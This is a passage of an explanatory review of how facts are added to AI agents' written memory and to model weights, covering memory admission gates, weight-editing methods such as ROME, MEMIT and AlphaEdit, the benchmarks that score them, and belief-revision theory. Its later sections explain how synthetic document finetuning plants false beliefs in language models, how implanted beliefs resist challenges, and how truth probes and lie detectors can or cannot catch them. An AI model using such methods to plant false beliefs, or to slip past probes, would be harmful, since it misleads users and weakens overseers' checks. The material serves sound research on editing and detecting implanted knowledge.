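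Zhang and Li tested the gate on sets of facts, half of which were false. When the source passages were short and clear, false facts fell from 50% of the memory to 1.2%, and the gate kept all the true ones. They treat this result as an upper limit, partly because they made some of the facts false by adding a clause that openly contradicted them. The gate did much worse on long real conversations. On one set, 34% of the admitted facts were still false, and the gate rejected 42% of the true ones. On another, 37% of the admitted facts were false, and it rejected 7% of the true ones. These sets were small, with 50 and 41 pairs of facts.

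Other gates check whether an entry is new. Zhang and Li describe one, A-MAC, that scores entries on novelty, recency and likely usefulness when retrieved. They argue that such gates can't detect errors. If Alice graduated in 2012, an entry giving 2015 is just as new, recent and relevant as the correct one. A replay test would also miss the wrong date unless one of the replayed tasks depended on it.

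An entry can also be true but harmful, or false but useful. For example, someone might propose this entry for the clothes shop's agent: "In March we refunded $900 without a manager because the courier's van had burned down." It is true and new, but it may lead the agent to pay other large refunds by itself. The entry "The payment system rejects refunds over $200" is false, but it makes the agent pass large refunds to a manager, as the shop wants. A truth gate would admit the first entry and reject the second, while a replay of ordinary refund requests would probably do the reverse.

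The false entry causes problems with other requests. A customer who asks about the delay gets an untrue explanation, and if a manager approves a $300 refund, the agent may not try to pay it. A replay set without such requests would not reveal either problem.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, adding true entries to the prompt lowered one model's average reward on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 56.7 to 51.0. These original records came from demonstrations of how to do the tasks. After refinement, the same memory raised the reward to 63.9. False content seems to do little damage to scores on some tests, as Cao and colleagues found when they trained BERT on text with swapped names. A rise in task scores is therefore poor evidence that an entry is true.

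The shop should therefore run both tests, starting with the quicker one. Zhang and Li's five questions take about a third of a second per fact. A round of KARMA with the model that gained the most used 41 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and took four and a half hours, although the token count includes the training cases and the time includes the final hold-out test. A truth check is little help when the entry is an instruction. "Refunds over $200 need a manager's approval" is true as soon as the shop adopts it, but the shop still doesn't know what the agent will do with it.

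### Agents with and without written advice

Running an agent with a full set of written advice and then with none shows how often plausible entries fail to help. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 9 billion weights, in *Agentic Knowledge-Model Co-Evolution via Consistency Regularization*. They compared several methods that turn an agent's past attempts into written skills or lessons. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, with the weights fixed.

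| Source of the written advice | Coding, 4B | Coding, 9B | Shopping, 4B | Shopping, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 50.1 | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| ReasoningBank | 34.3 | 47.4 | 18.9 | 22.9 |
| ACE | 31.8 | 51.9 | 27.7 | 31.9 |
| EvoSkill | 40.8 | 46.3 | 44.3 | 48.3 |
| SkillOpt | 39.3 | 51.1 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| SPLICE (Chen and colleagues' method) | 47.1 | 55.6 | 58.2 | 59.7 |

Every method helped a great deal on the shopping tasks. On the coding tasks, four of the ten results with advice were worse than the result without it, and ACE lowered the smaller model's score by 7 points. The models could already solve 39% and 50% of the coding tasks without advice, so the advice could disrupt more behaviour that already worked.

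Liang and colleagues' results on WebShop fit this explanation. Their larger model bought the right product 41.6% of the time with no memory. Nine of the ten rival ways of supplying memories did worse, and the tenth did 0.2 points better. ReasoningBank, which had more than doubled the success rate of Chen and colleagues' 9B model in the same simulated shop, lowered this model's rate to 31.0%. The models and prompts differed between the two papers, so the starting level may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, advice that helped one agent may not help another, so each new agent needs its own run without the advice.

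SPLICE did best in all four columns and also tests its advice most thoroughly. Chen and colleagues observe that one failure can suggest several reasonable lessons. For example, an agent that bought a garment in the wrong size could learn to include the size in its search, or to check which size is selected before paying. If the product page lists the right size but has a different one preselected, only the second lesson helps.

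SPLICE therefore has a language model analyse the same attempts in three ways, which gives three candidate versions of the advice. The agent replays the tasks with each. For each task, the program calculates the gain of each version over the current advice, takes the smaller gain in every pair of versions, and averages the three results:

common gain = [min(Δ₁, Δ₂) + min(Δ₁, Δ₃) + min(Δ₂, Δ₃)] / 3

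If one version turns a failure into a success and the other two change nothing, the gains are 1, 0 and 0, and the common gain is 0. If two of the three turn the failure into a success, the common gain is 1/3. The common gain therefore discounts a single lucky run. A language model then writes an update from the tasks with the highest common gains, and the update is kept only if it raises the score on a separate validation set. This testing can't account for all of SPLICE's lead over the other methods, because the methods also differ in how they write the advice.

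### Where the acceptance tests are weak

UpliftMem and the attention-guided method both test an entry on the task that produced it, so an entry can pass by containing the answer. If the shop's agent mishandles the return of a $340 coat, the note "Send the $340 coat to a manager" will fix that case but won't help with a $400 jacket. Retries also make a lucky pass more likely. If an agent would succeed on 30% of fresh attempts anyway, it has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, even if rewriting the entry has no effect. Hong and colleagues' gains on separate test tasks show that many of their edits were useful, but any single entry may have passed by luck. The obvious fix is to test each entry on several related tasks that its author, human or model, has not seen.

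KARMA and MIRA use separate cases, but small gains on a few cases are mostly noise. If chance switched 20 of KARMA's 160 cases between right and wrong, an edit with no effect would pass about 41% of the time. KARMA also uses the same 160 cases in every round, which gradually favours edits that happen to suit them. The measured gain also depends on which cases are used for training and testing. When Miao and colleagues repeated one setting with five random selections of cases, the gain on the hold-out cases ranged from 0.9 to 11.3 points.

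An entry that passes in one setting may do harm in another. In KARMA, one model built up knowledge for car products that passed the acceptance tests and raised the hold-out score in that category by 0.6 points. The same knowledge lowered the score in all five other product categories, by 1.9 to 5.9 points. A team that shares one memory among several agents would need to test each new entry by replaying tasks from every agent.

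These tests are narrowest in what they measure. KARMA's score leaves out the size of a budget change, the choice of item and the merchant's revenue. It rewards agreement with past decisions, so an edit that copies a common mistake by merchants will pass. UpliftMem measures success and cost, and the attention-guided method measures success or reward. None of the acceptance rules checks whether the agent has become less honest, more careless with personal data or more willing to help with a harmful request.

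KARMA's average hid a loss even within task success. In the car category, one of the models got better at price changes and worse at decisions about items, so the total hardly changed. A display like SEEK's, which counted the cases for each disease separately, would have shown this. The shop could count refunds, exchanges and complaints separately, and add a fixed set of requests that the agent must keep refusing. If the refund note made the agent worse at handling exchanges, the staff could reword the note to exclude them before adding it.

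## How is a fact edited in a model's weights, and how is the edit scored?

A fact in a model's weights has no separate entry, unlike a note in a written store. Knowledge editing in the narrow sense therefore works only if some part of the weights behaves enough like an entry for a developer to overwrite it.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

A language model passes text through a series of layers and represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. One part of each layer, called the MLP, processes each token's vector separately. In its last step it multiplies a vector k by a table of weights, the matrix W:

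W k = v

*SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) explains that editing methods treat W as a store that keeps a value v under a key k. In "Chrome was developed by Google", the key represents Chrome and the value represents the fact that Google developed it. To make the model answer "Apple", an editing method changes W so that the key for Chrome gives a different value.

This view rests on experiments that trace where a model recalls a fact. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, first ran each model normally and recorded its internal vectors. They ran it again after adding random noise to the subject's name, which usually stopped it from giving the right answer. With the noise still in place, they restored the recorded vectors at one place and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Apart from the point where the model is about to answer,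 restoring vectors helped most in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, and mainly in the MLP. Most editing methods make their changes there. Tracing is only a rough guide, because in one small model it pointed to the first token of the name, while edits worked best at the last.

The method reads the key from the model at that last token, averaging over several possible preceding texts. It finds the new value by making many small adjustments until "Apple" becomes a likely completion of "Chrome was developed by". A penalty discourages adjustments that would alter how the model completes "Chrome is a".

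### Overwriting one key

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, turned this idea into a formula. Let k* be the key and v* the new value, and let K be a large sample of other keys. ROME chooses the matrix that gives k* exactly the value v* and changes the values of the other keys as little as possible in total:

W′ = W + (v* − W k*) (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ k*)

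Here C = K Kᵀ describes how the other keys overlap, and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. The first bracket is the difference between the new value and the current one. The second bracket determines how much the edit changes the value for each key.

For example, suppose each vector has two numbers and W is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Suppose also that the other keys are uncorrelated, so C is the identity too. The edit should make the key (1, 0) give the value (0, 1). The gap is (−1, 1), and the formula gives a new matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

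| Key | Value before | After ROME's edit | After an edit that protects (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited key, so ROME's edit leaves its value unchanged. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited key by 0.6, so 0.6 of the gap is added to its value. The same seems to happen in real models. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that edits to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, broke more of the facts they should have preserved when those facts' keys lay closer to the edited key. This is a correlation across naturally occurring facts, but it is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

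Meng and colleagues followed ROME with MEMIT (2023), which writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit (2025), by Junfeng Fang and colleagues, also protects existing knowledge. It collects the keys for a large set of facts in a matrix K₀, finds the directions in which those keys hardly extend, and restricts the weight change Δ to those directions. As a result, Δ K₀ = 0, and the protected keys still map to the same values.

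The last column of the table applies this idea to the small example, leaving out the terms that AlphaEdit adds to keep its changes small. If (0.6, 0.8) is the protected key, the only free direction is at right angles to it. The new matrix has rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). The protected key keeps its value, but the edit changes the value for (0, 1), which ROME's edit did not. If both keys were protected, no edit would be possible. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they leave more room for edits, but AlphaEdit still protects only the sampled knowledge, and only approximately.

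Park and colleagues point out that the keys of different subjects share a large component, which might reflect, for example, that the subjects are all proper nouns. Their method, SUIT, estimates this component from 10,000 subjects and removes it from the key before calculating the change to the weights. It also limits the new value to two directions, one meant to make the new answer more likely and one meant to make the old answer less likely. On questions about neighbouring subjects, the shared component accounted for 68% of the disturbance from MEMIT and 81% of that from AlphaEdit, but only 2% of that from SUIT.

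### The standard scores

Researchers usually judge an edit by three scores. In an example from *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the edit teaches a model that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola.

*Reliability* is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the original question, "To whom was Grete Stern married?" *Generalisation* is the share for which it also gives the new answer to a rewording, such as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" *Locality* is the share of other questions, such as when a clock tower in London was built, that the model answers the same way as before the edit.

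A locality score depends heavily on which other questions the test includes. CounterFact, a widely used benchmark of false facts, uses questions about close neighbours of the edited fact. If the edit moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome, the test includes a question about which city something else in Paris is in. Park and colleagues used CounterFact to test Meta's Llama 3 after 1,000 edits in batches of 100. They scored locality both by whether the model still gave the old answer and by whether it merely assigned the old answer a higher probability than the one from the edit.

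| Method | Reliability (%) | Generalisation (%) | Locality, by answer (%) | Locality, by probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 76.2 | 74.0 | 28.2 | 71.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 88.7 | 31.0 | 72.7 |
| SUIT | 99.7 | 90.3 | 74.2 | 84.4 |

The looser test, which compares probabilities, misses most of the damage. A model can lose the fact that a museum is in Paris and still pass if it assigns Rome an even lower probability. After editing with MEND, an older method, the model scored 0%, 0% and 1% when it had to give the answers, but 53%, 53% and 48% on the probability test, which is about chance.

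### Six tests of the consequences

None of these scores measures whether the edit also updates facts that follow from the new one. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark for this, RippleEdits. A *ripple effect* is a change in the model's knowledge of anything other than the target. RippleEdits covers facts within two steps of the edited one. In the paper's main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a fictitious extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

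| Criterion | Example question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Nicholas Carminowe |
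| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

Park and colleagues compared three methods on 100 single edits to facts about well-known subjects. The figures are percentages of right answers.

| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 18.8 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
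| Compositionality I | 25.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Compositionality II | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Subject aliasing | 13.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Preservation | 7.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Relation specificity | 22.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 |

Models edited with AlphaEdit or SUIT also apply the new fact to another name for Prince, but they mostly fail to reverse the relation. None of the methods gets the model to answer the question about the founder of Paisley Park Records. One likely reason is that the edit attaches the new fact to the key for "Prince", and that name doesn't appear in the question. With only 100 edits, chance could easily explain the differences between AlphaEdit and SUIT.

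The results in MEMIT's column warrant more caution. Park and Jo also ran MEMIT on 100 edits to well-known subjects, using Llama 3, and reported 100% for both subject aliasing and preservation, where *SUIT* reports 13.1% and 7.4%. The reason for the difference is unclear. Both papers report 19% for logical generalisation, and Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, found 18.6% for MEMIT on a version of Llama 3.

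Models can score much higher when the new fact is put in the prompt instead of edited into the weights, so the low scores after editing don't mean that they can't work out the consequences. Cohen and colleagues put the fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". On well-known subjects, an early Llama model then scored 57.2% on logical generalisation, compared with 22.0% after a ROME edit, and 78.0% on relation specificity, compared with 20.6%.

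Dong and colleagues improved the weight edits by also editing the facts that follow from the changed one. Their system collects logical rules, such as "the first lady of the United States is the president's spouse", uses them to work out which other facts should change, and then edits all of these facts together. With this system, MEMIT's logical generalisation rose from 18.6% to 58.7%, but its reliability fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, partly because MEMIT handles several edits to the same subject badly.

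Edits that make the wanted changes to related facts often make unwanted ones too. Huang and colleagues pooled all the related facts in RippleEdits that should change and found that five methods updated 63% of them on average, but the same edits broke 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit updated 67% and broke 71%, despite its protected keys. Before changing any weights, Huang and colleagues' own method checks whether the planned values would still produce the intended answers, and it abandons the edit if too many fail.

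### Scoring only the edits that worked

RippleEdits includes an edit in a method's score only if the model gives the new answer afterwards, because a model that never learned about Carminowe can't be expected to name his siblings. But this rule scores each method on a different set of questions, so a method that manages only easy edits is tested only on the questions that go with those edits.

Park and Jo's results show how misleading this can be. They adapted MEMIT to LLaDA, a model that fills in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right, and then corrected a weakness in how the adapted method handled answers of several tokens. The correction raised the share of edits that worked from 18% to 58%, while logical generalisation fell from 33% to 14%. But on the edits that worked both with and without the correction, logical generalisation was 33% each time, so the overall drop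 is not evidence that the correction made generalisation worse. Only nine edits with suitable questions were left for that comparison, so it can't rule out a real loss.

A fairer report would give the share of edits that worked, the scores on edits that worked for every method, and an overall score that counts failed edits as failures. A developer deciding whether to commit an edit needs the overall score most, because users will encounter the failed edits too.

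RippleEdits also keeps only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) scored an unedited model alongside the edited ones, without this filter. On RippleEdits, unedited GPT-J gave matching answers 54.3% of the time, a higher rate than with any of the four editing methods they tried. Many of the questions concern facts that should stay the same, so a model that hasn't learned the new fact still gets them right.

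### Giving away part of the answer

Many studies measured reliability with *teacher forcing*. The test checks the model's prediction for each token of the right answer, and supplies the correct token before checking the next one, whatever the model predicted. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that would have started with the wrong name can still earn most of the marks, because it is given the correct earlier tokens each time it predicts the next one.

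The same tests also cut the model's answer off at the length of the correct one. A real user doesn't know that length, and an edited model often keeps generating text past that point. Yang and colleagues found models that repeated Röntgen's name over and over. Others, asked about April Fools' Day, began with the expected answer, "April 1st", and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

They changed the test one feature at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the figures are reliability scores in percent.

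| Test | Finetuning one layer | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| The prompt includes instructions | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| A judge marks the whole answer right or wrong | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| The model decides where to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Teacher forcing accounts for 8 to 14 points of the drop, and stopping at the right length accounts for 18 to 23. The paper's headline figures are about 96% in earlier work and 38.5% in a realistic test, but that average covers six methods on an older Llama model. Two of them scored 1% and 22%, while ROME scored 58.5%. The drop is still large for every method, and it also appears on zsRE, an older set of questions, where the average fell from 95.6% to 43.8%.

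Some papers still use the lenient test. Park and colleagues give credit for each correct token under teacher forcing on zsRE, where unedited Llama 3 scores 35.9%. Pohl and colleagues show that much of such a score can come from the scoring method. They report that unedited GPT-J scored 27.8% on zsRE with teacher forcing and 6.6% when it had to write the answer itself.

Letting the model write freely creates other errors if the scoring only searches for the expected words. One model had to complete "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", with "Rome" as the expected answer. It wrote about the Italian Parliament and mentioned in a later sentence that De Gasperi was born in Rome, and the test counted this as correct. Pohl and colleagues found that such false matches became more common when answers were longer than about 30 tokens.

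How an edit is scored can change which method does best. On CounterFact, MEMIT came first among the four methods on GPT-J when the model only had to rank the new answer above the old one, but putting the facts in the prompt did better when the model had to write the answer.

### Which other beliefs ought to change?

Even with better marking, someone has to decide which answers are right. When the shop added its refund note, the agent also began to pass expensive exchanges to a manager. That may be sensible if the rule exists to prevent fraud, but it is a mistake if the rule exists to protect the shop's cash. The note doesn't include the rule's purpose, and the test can't count the change as a gain or a loss until that purpose is settled.

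Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that model editing is a form of belief revision, a problem that philosophers have worked on for decades without agreeing on a solution. The classical theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. Revising the set means adding a sentence and giving up whatever conflicts with it.

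AGM sets conditions that any rational revision of beliefs must meet, and three of them resemble the standard scores for edits. The person must believe the new sentence afterwards (reliability). The same belief in different words must lead to the same result (generalisation). The person should also give up no more than consistency demands (locality). AGM treats the person's beliefs as a set that contains everything that follows from them, so a revision must also include the ripple effects that editing methods mostly miss.

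Such complete sets are an idealisation. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a more practical alternative, the belief base, which needn't contain everything that follows from it. A written store is similar, because an agent can work out consequences from its entries when needed. If the staff change an entry, the conclusions can change with it, whereas a model's weights don't mark which facts depend on which.

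These conditions leave even an ideal reasoner with a choice. Hase and colleagues ask what a model should conclude if it learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) outlines Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon's version of AGM, which uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might be. After a revision, a person believes whatever holds in all the worlds that fit the new sentence and are closest to the old beliefs. Making both men American or both Canadian changes one nationality, while making both French changes two. If the closest worlds are those that change the fewest facts, the reasoner should drop the French option and suspend judgement between the other two. A test that accepts only a single nationality would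 mark this as a failure.

Dong and colleagues describe a similar tie. If an edit makes two people siblings, they should have the same father, but either of their current fathers could be the one they share. The two outcomes correspond to different adoptions and can't both be true. Their system keeps both possibilities and lets the user choose. A test could accept either father, provided the model gives the same one for both siblings.

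One defence of AGM is that it describes rational revision, not what people do. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, accepts that real cases can break the theory's conditions and calls those revisions irrational. That may save the theory as a standard, but it doesn't help a tester choose between two revisions that both meet the conditions.

Hase and colleagues prefer a Bayesian standard, in which beliefs come in degrees and new evidence shifts them according to the rules of probability. This standard can express an even split between two answers, such as American and Canadian. But the right shift depends on prior beliefs, so two rational reasoners can draw different conclusions from the same fact. Dong and colleagues found this problem in RippleEdits. A question may assume that a university is in one city when the model believes it is in another,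 so a correct inference from the model's own beliefs counts as an error. They dropped such questions, rewrote them to match the model's beliefs, or stated the assumed fact in the prompt.

To compare edits against exact answers, Hase and colleagues generated sentences from a database of facts, trained a small language model on them from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. They used the Bayesian model to calculate how much each related probability should change after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from the correct ones. So, at least for a small model in an artificial setting, editing a fact fails to update related facts properly even when the correct answers are well defined.

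A final difficulty is that an editing method gets only a bare statement, such as "The Space Needle is in London", with no source or explanation. A person who heard this might conclude that someone had moved the tower, that London had built a copy, or that the speaker was joking, and each conclusion would change different beliefs. The documents generated for synthetic document finetuning can also describe how the tower came to be in London.

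## How can one tell whether a model believes an added fact or only repeats it?

Suppose a developer wants a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. After the change, the model answers "450°F" when asked directly. It may now believe this, or it may only have learned a new reply to that question. The difference matters when someone asks the model to program an oven, disputes its answer or trains it further.

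In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this false fact and 23 others, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. They compared persuasive prompts, AlphaEdit and synthetic document finetuning (SDF). Their main measure was the *belief rate*, the share of a model's answers that treat the added fact as true.

### From one fact to 40,000 documents

SDF starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact holds. The description includes background, supporting evidence and consequences, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance. The rest of the procedure goes as follows:

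1. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and proposes ideas for each kind.
2. It writes a document for each idea, then criticises and revises it.
3. The developer puts a short tag at the start of every generated document and mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. The developer finetunes a finished chat model to predict the text of this collection, as in pretraining, but doesn't train it to predict the tags.

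For each fact, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens each, along with 40,000 web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact.

The web pages and the tag make the model less likely to bring up the fact everywhere. In one of the paper's examples, a model given a false fact about the ALS drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug in advice on careers in healthcare policy. With the tag, the model can learn to expect the subject there rather than at the start of every text.

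The variety of the documents affects how widely the model applies the fact. Training on paraphrases of the description worked about as well as SDF on direct questions, but the model used the fact much less in other contexts. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference, and even labelling a document false weakened the model's belief only in the least plausible facts.

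For the prompting method, Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into single statements and made an edit for each one. They grouped the facts into four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
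| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US dropped the tariffs it announced in April 2025 before they took effect |

SDF's success depended heavily on how plausible the added fact was, measured by the probability that the original model gave to the false option in a two-option question. This probability explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures of success.

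### Does the model apply the fact elsewhere?

Slocum and colleagues used three tests of what they call generality. In the first, the model does a task in which the fact matters indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. In the second, it answers a question about a consequence of the fact, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs, without the question mentioning the fact. In the third, it makes a rough numerical estimate, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.

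SDF and prompting both gave high belief rates on the tasks, except for the egregious facts, and also affected answers about consequences and estimates. For example, the false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit did poorly on all three tests and often implanted one consequence of a fact without the rest.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which edits single facts, because the description of a whole event doesn't divide neatly into them. Without the context, the model couldn't connect the statements, but including it made the edit less precise. Adding more rewordings of each statement didn't reliably help.

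For false events dated after the training data ends, the behavioural difference is smaller than the belief rate suggests, because the original model already found many of these events plausible. When asked about them directly, the SDF model declined to answer about 20% of the time and the original model about 50%. The researchers left out these refusals, so the rates cover only the questions each model answered.

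### Does the fact survive a challenge?

Prompting looked much less successful once the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a passage written as if the false fact were true. In a third, another language model argued against the fact over four turns of conversation.

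The Kansas example, in which voters actually rejected the amendment, shows the difference. After the warning about false finetuning, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models answered that it had failed. In the debate, the SDF model defended its answer with details about rural turnout from the invented description. The prompted model eventually called its own account "problematic".

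Across all the facts, the warning only slightly lowered the belief rate of models trained with SDF, and most of their beliefs survived the debate. Belief in egregious facts was weaker. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a passage. Beliefs also hold up less well under push-back with a variant of SDF that trains a model to adopt facts listed in its prompt, according to *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026).

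More reasoning did not help Qwen3-32B recover the truth after Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in it. They asked the model for up to 30 steps of thought, for increasingly rigorous analysis or for a simulated working day of thinking, and in some runs they forced the reasoning to an exact length. None of these methods consistently lowered the belief rate, and the model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer it noted that 350°F was common advice but still chose the implanted 450°F. The reasoning never exceeded 1,200 tokens, because the model only repeated itself after that. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models may lack training in questioning their own beliefs, so a future model with such training might do better.

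A model could also pass many of these tests by only pretending to believe the fact. To check this, the researchers told the original model to pretend that a false fact was true. It scored well on direct questions. But in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, it gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did, at least for subtle facts and events before the training data ends. This is good evidence that SDF does more than teach the model to pretend.

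Documents changed the SDF models' answers more than arguments did. The belief rate fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts. But the original model also abandoned true facts when the search returned the false account, and the effect was about as large for most kinds of fact. An implanted fact is therefore not necessarily weaker than the model's other knowledge just because a search result can override it.

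### What a probe can read

All of these tests rely on the model's answers. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity instead. It takes the vector h that represents a piece of text at one layer, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is the list of learned weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts them so that p is high for true statements and low for false ones. The weights describe a direction in the model's internal space, and the probe works if true statements lie further along this direction than false ones.

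Slocum and colleagues trained such a probe on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge, such as that an airline is a company or that it is a plant. They then applied it to pairs of statements about each implanted fact. A pair counted as a success only if the probe classed the implanted version ("450°F") as true and the alternative ("350°F") as false. SDF had a high success rate on most kinds of fact, but not on the most egregious ones.

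Facts added by prompting also passed this test, even though the effects of prompting often disappeared when the model was challenged. A fact can therefore pass without being robust. The result also depends on the format of the statements. When the researchers presented them as ordinary chat answers instead of multiple-choice ones, the probe classed many false statements as true even in the original model.

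Researchers disagree about how well truth probes transfer to new settings. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a probe trained on plain statements can perform poorly on chats. But in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), such a probe ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time when the researchers put the statements into Llama 3.3 70B's chat format. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) could reconcile such findings. It proposes that a model has several directions for truth, some of which work across many subjects and some in only one. A probe's success would then depend on which directions it had learned.

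### Detectable does not mean disbelieved

The first probe tests whether an implanted fact resembles true statements in general. Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test, searching for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They used SDF to add 20 false facts and 20 true ones to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and collected 20 more facts that they did not implant. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact.

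This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It failed on all the events dated after the training data ends and on three of the five dated earlier. It could not distinguish the most plausible false facts from real knowledge.

The model may have believed some of the facts that the probe caught, because SDF leaves traces other than disbelief that a probe could use. The generated documents contain far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, perhaps because a model writing about an unusual fact tends to present it as a discovery. When the researchers broke the probe's direction down into recognisable components, they found the expected ones for false claims and conspiracy theories, but also components for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal or conventional something is. A person can believe something and still find it surprising, and the same may be true of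 a model.

The researchers controlled for this problem by implanting the 20 true facts with the same method, since a probe that merely detected SDF would wrongly class them as false. When they left these facts out of the probe's training, it caught more of the false events set before the end of the model's training data. This suggests that the probe was partly detecting the method rather than the falsehood.

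*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that SDF can leave obvious traces. The researchers compared models' internal activity before and after finetuning on the first few tokens of unrelated web pages. They gave the differences to an AI agent, which had to work out what each model had been trained on. The agent was over 30 times better at identifying specific details than agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of these traces. To save computation, Slocum and colleagues left the web pages they usually mix into training out of their stricter probe experiment, so their usual procedure might have made the implanted facts harder to detect.

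A probe can also miss a distinction that the model does represent. Suppose the true answer in every training example is also the answer the model is told to give. The probe then cannot learn which of the two to track. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) finds that a truth probe can fail for this reason even though another linear classifier could still recover the truth.

### Recalling a fact without using it

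In 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found that after SDF its models answered direct questions about an implanted fact correctly, but the fact often had no effect on their reasoning or actions in later tasks. Slocum and colleagues had found the opposite with Llama. Apollo mainly used two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and its tasks were different and its documents longer, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

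Apollo dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages, to make the facts come up more readily. It also wrote documents that were closer to the test tasks. For instance, a model that is rewriting a program in TypeScript is more likely to be affected by a document about what European regulators require when someone rewrites TypeScript programs than by one about their general preference for cautious programming.

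These changes are useful for making a model act on a fact in one setting. But they weaken the test as evidence of belief, because the model may have learned to use the fact only in that setting. Dropping the tag and the web pages also removes the safeguards that keep a fact out of unrelated answers.

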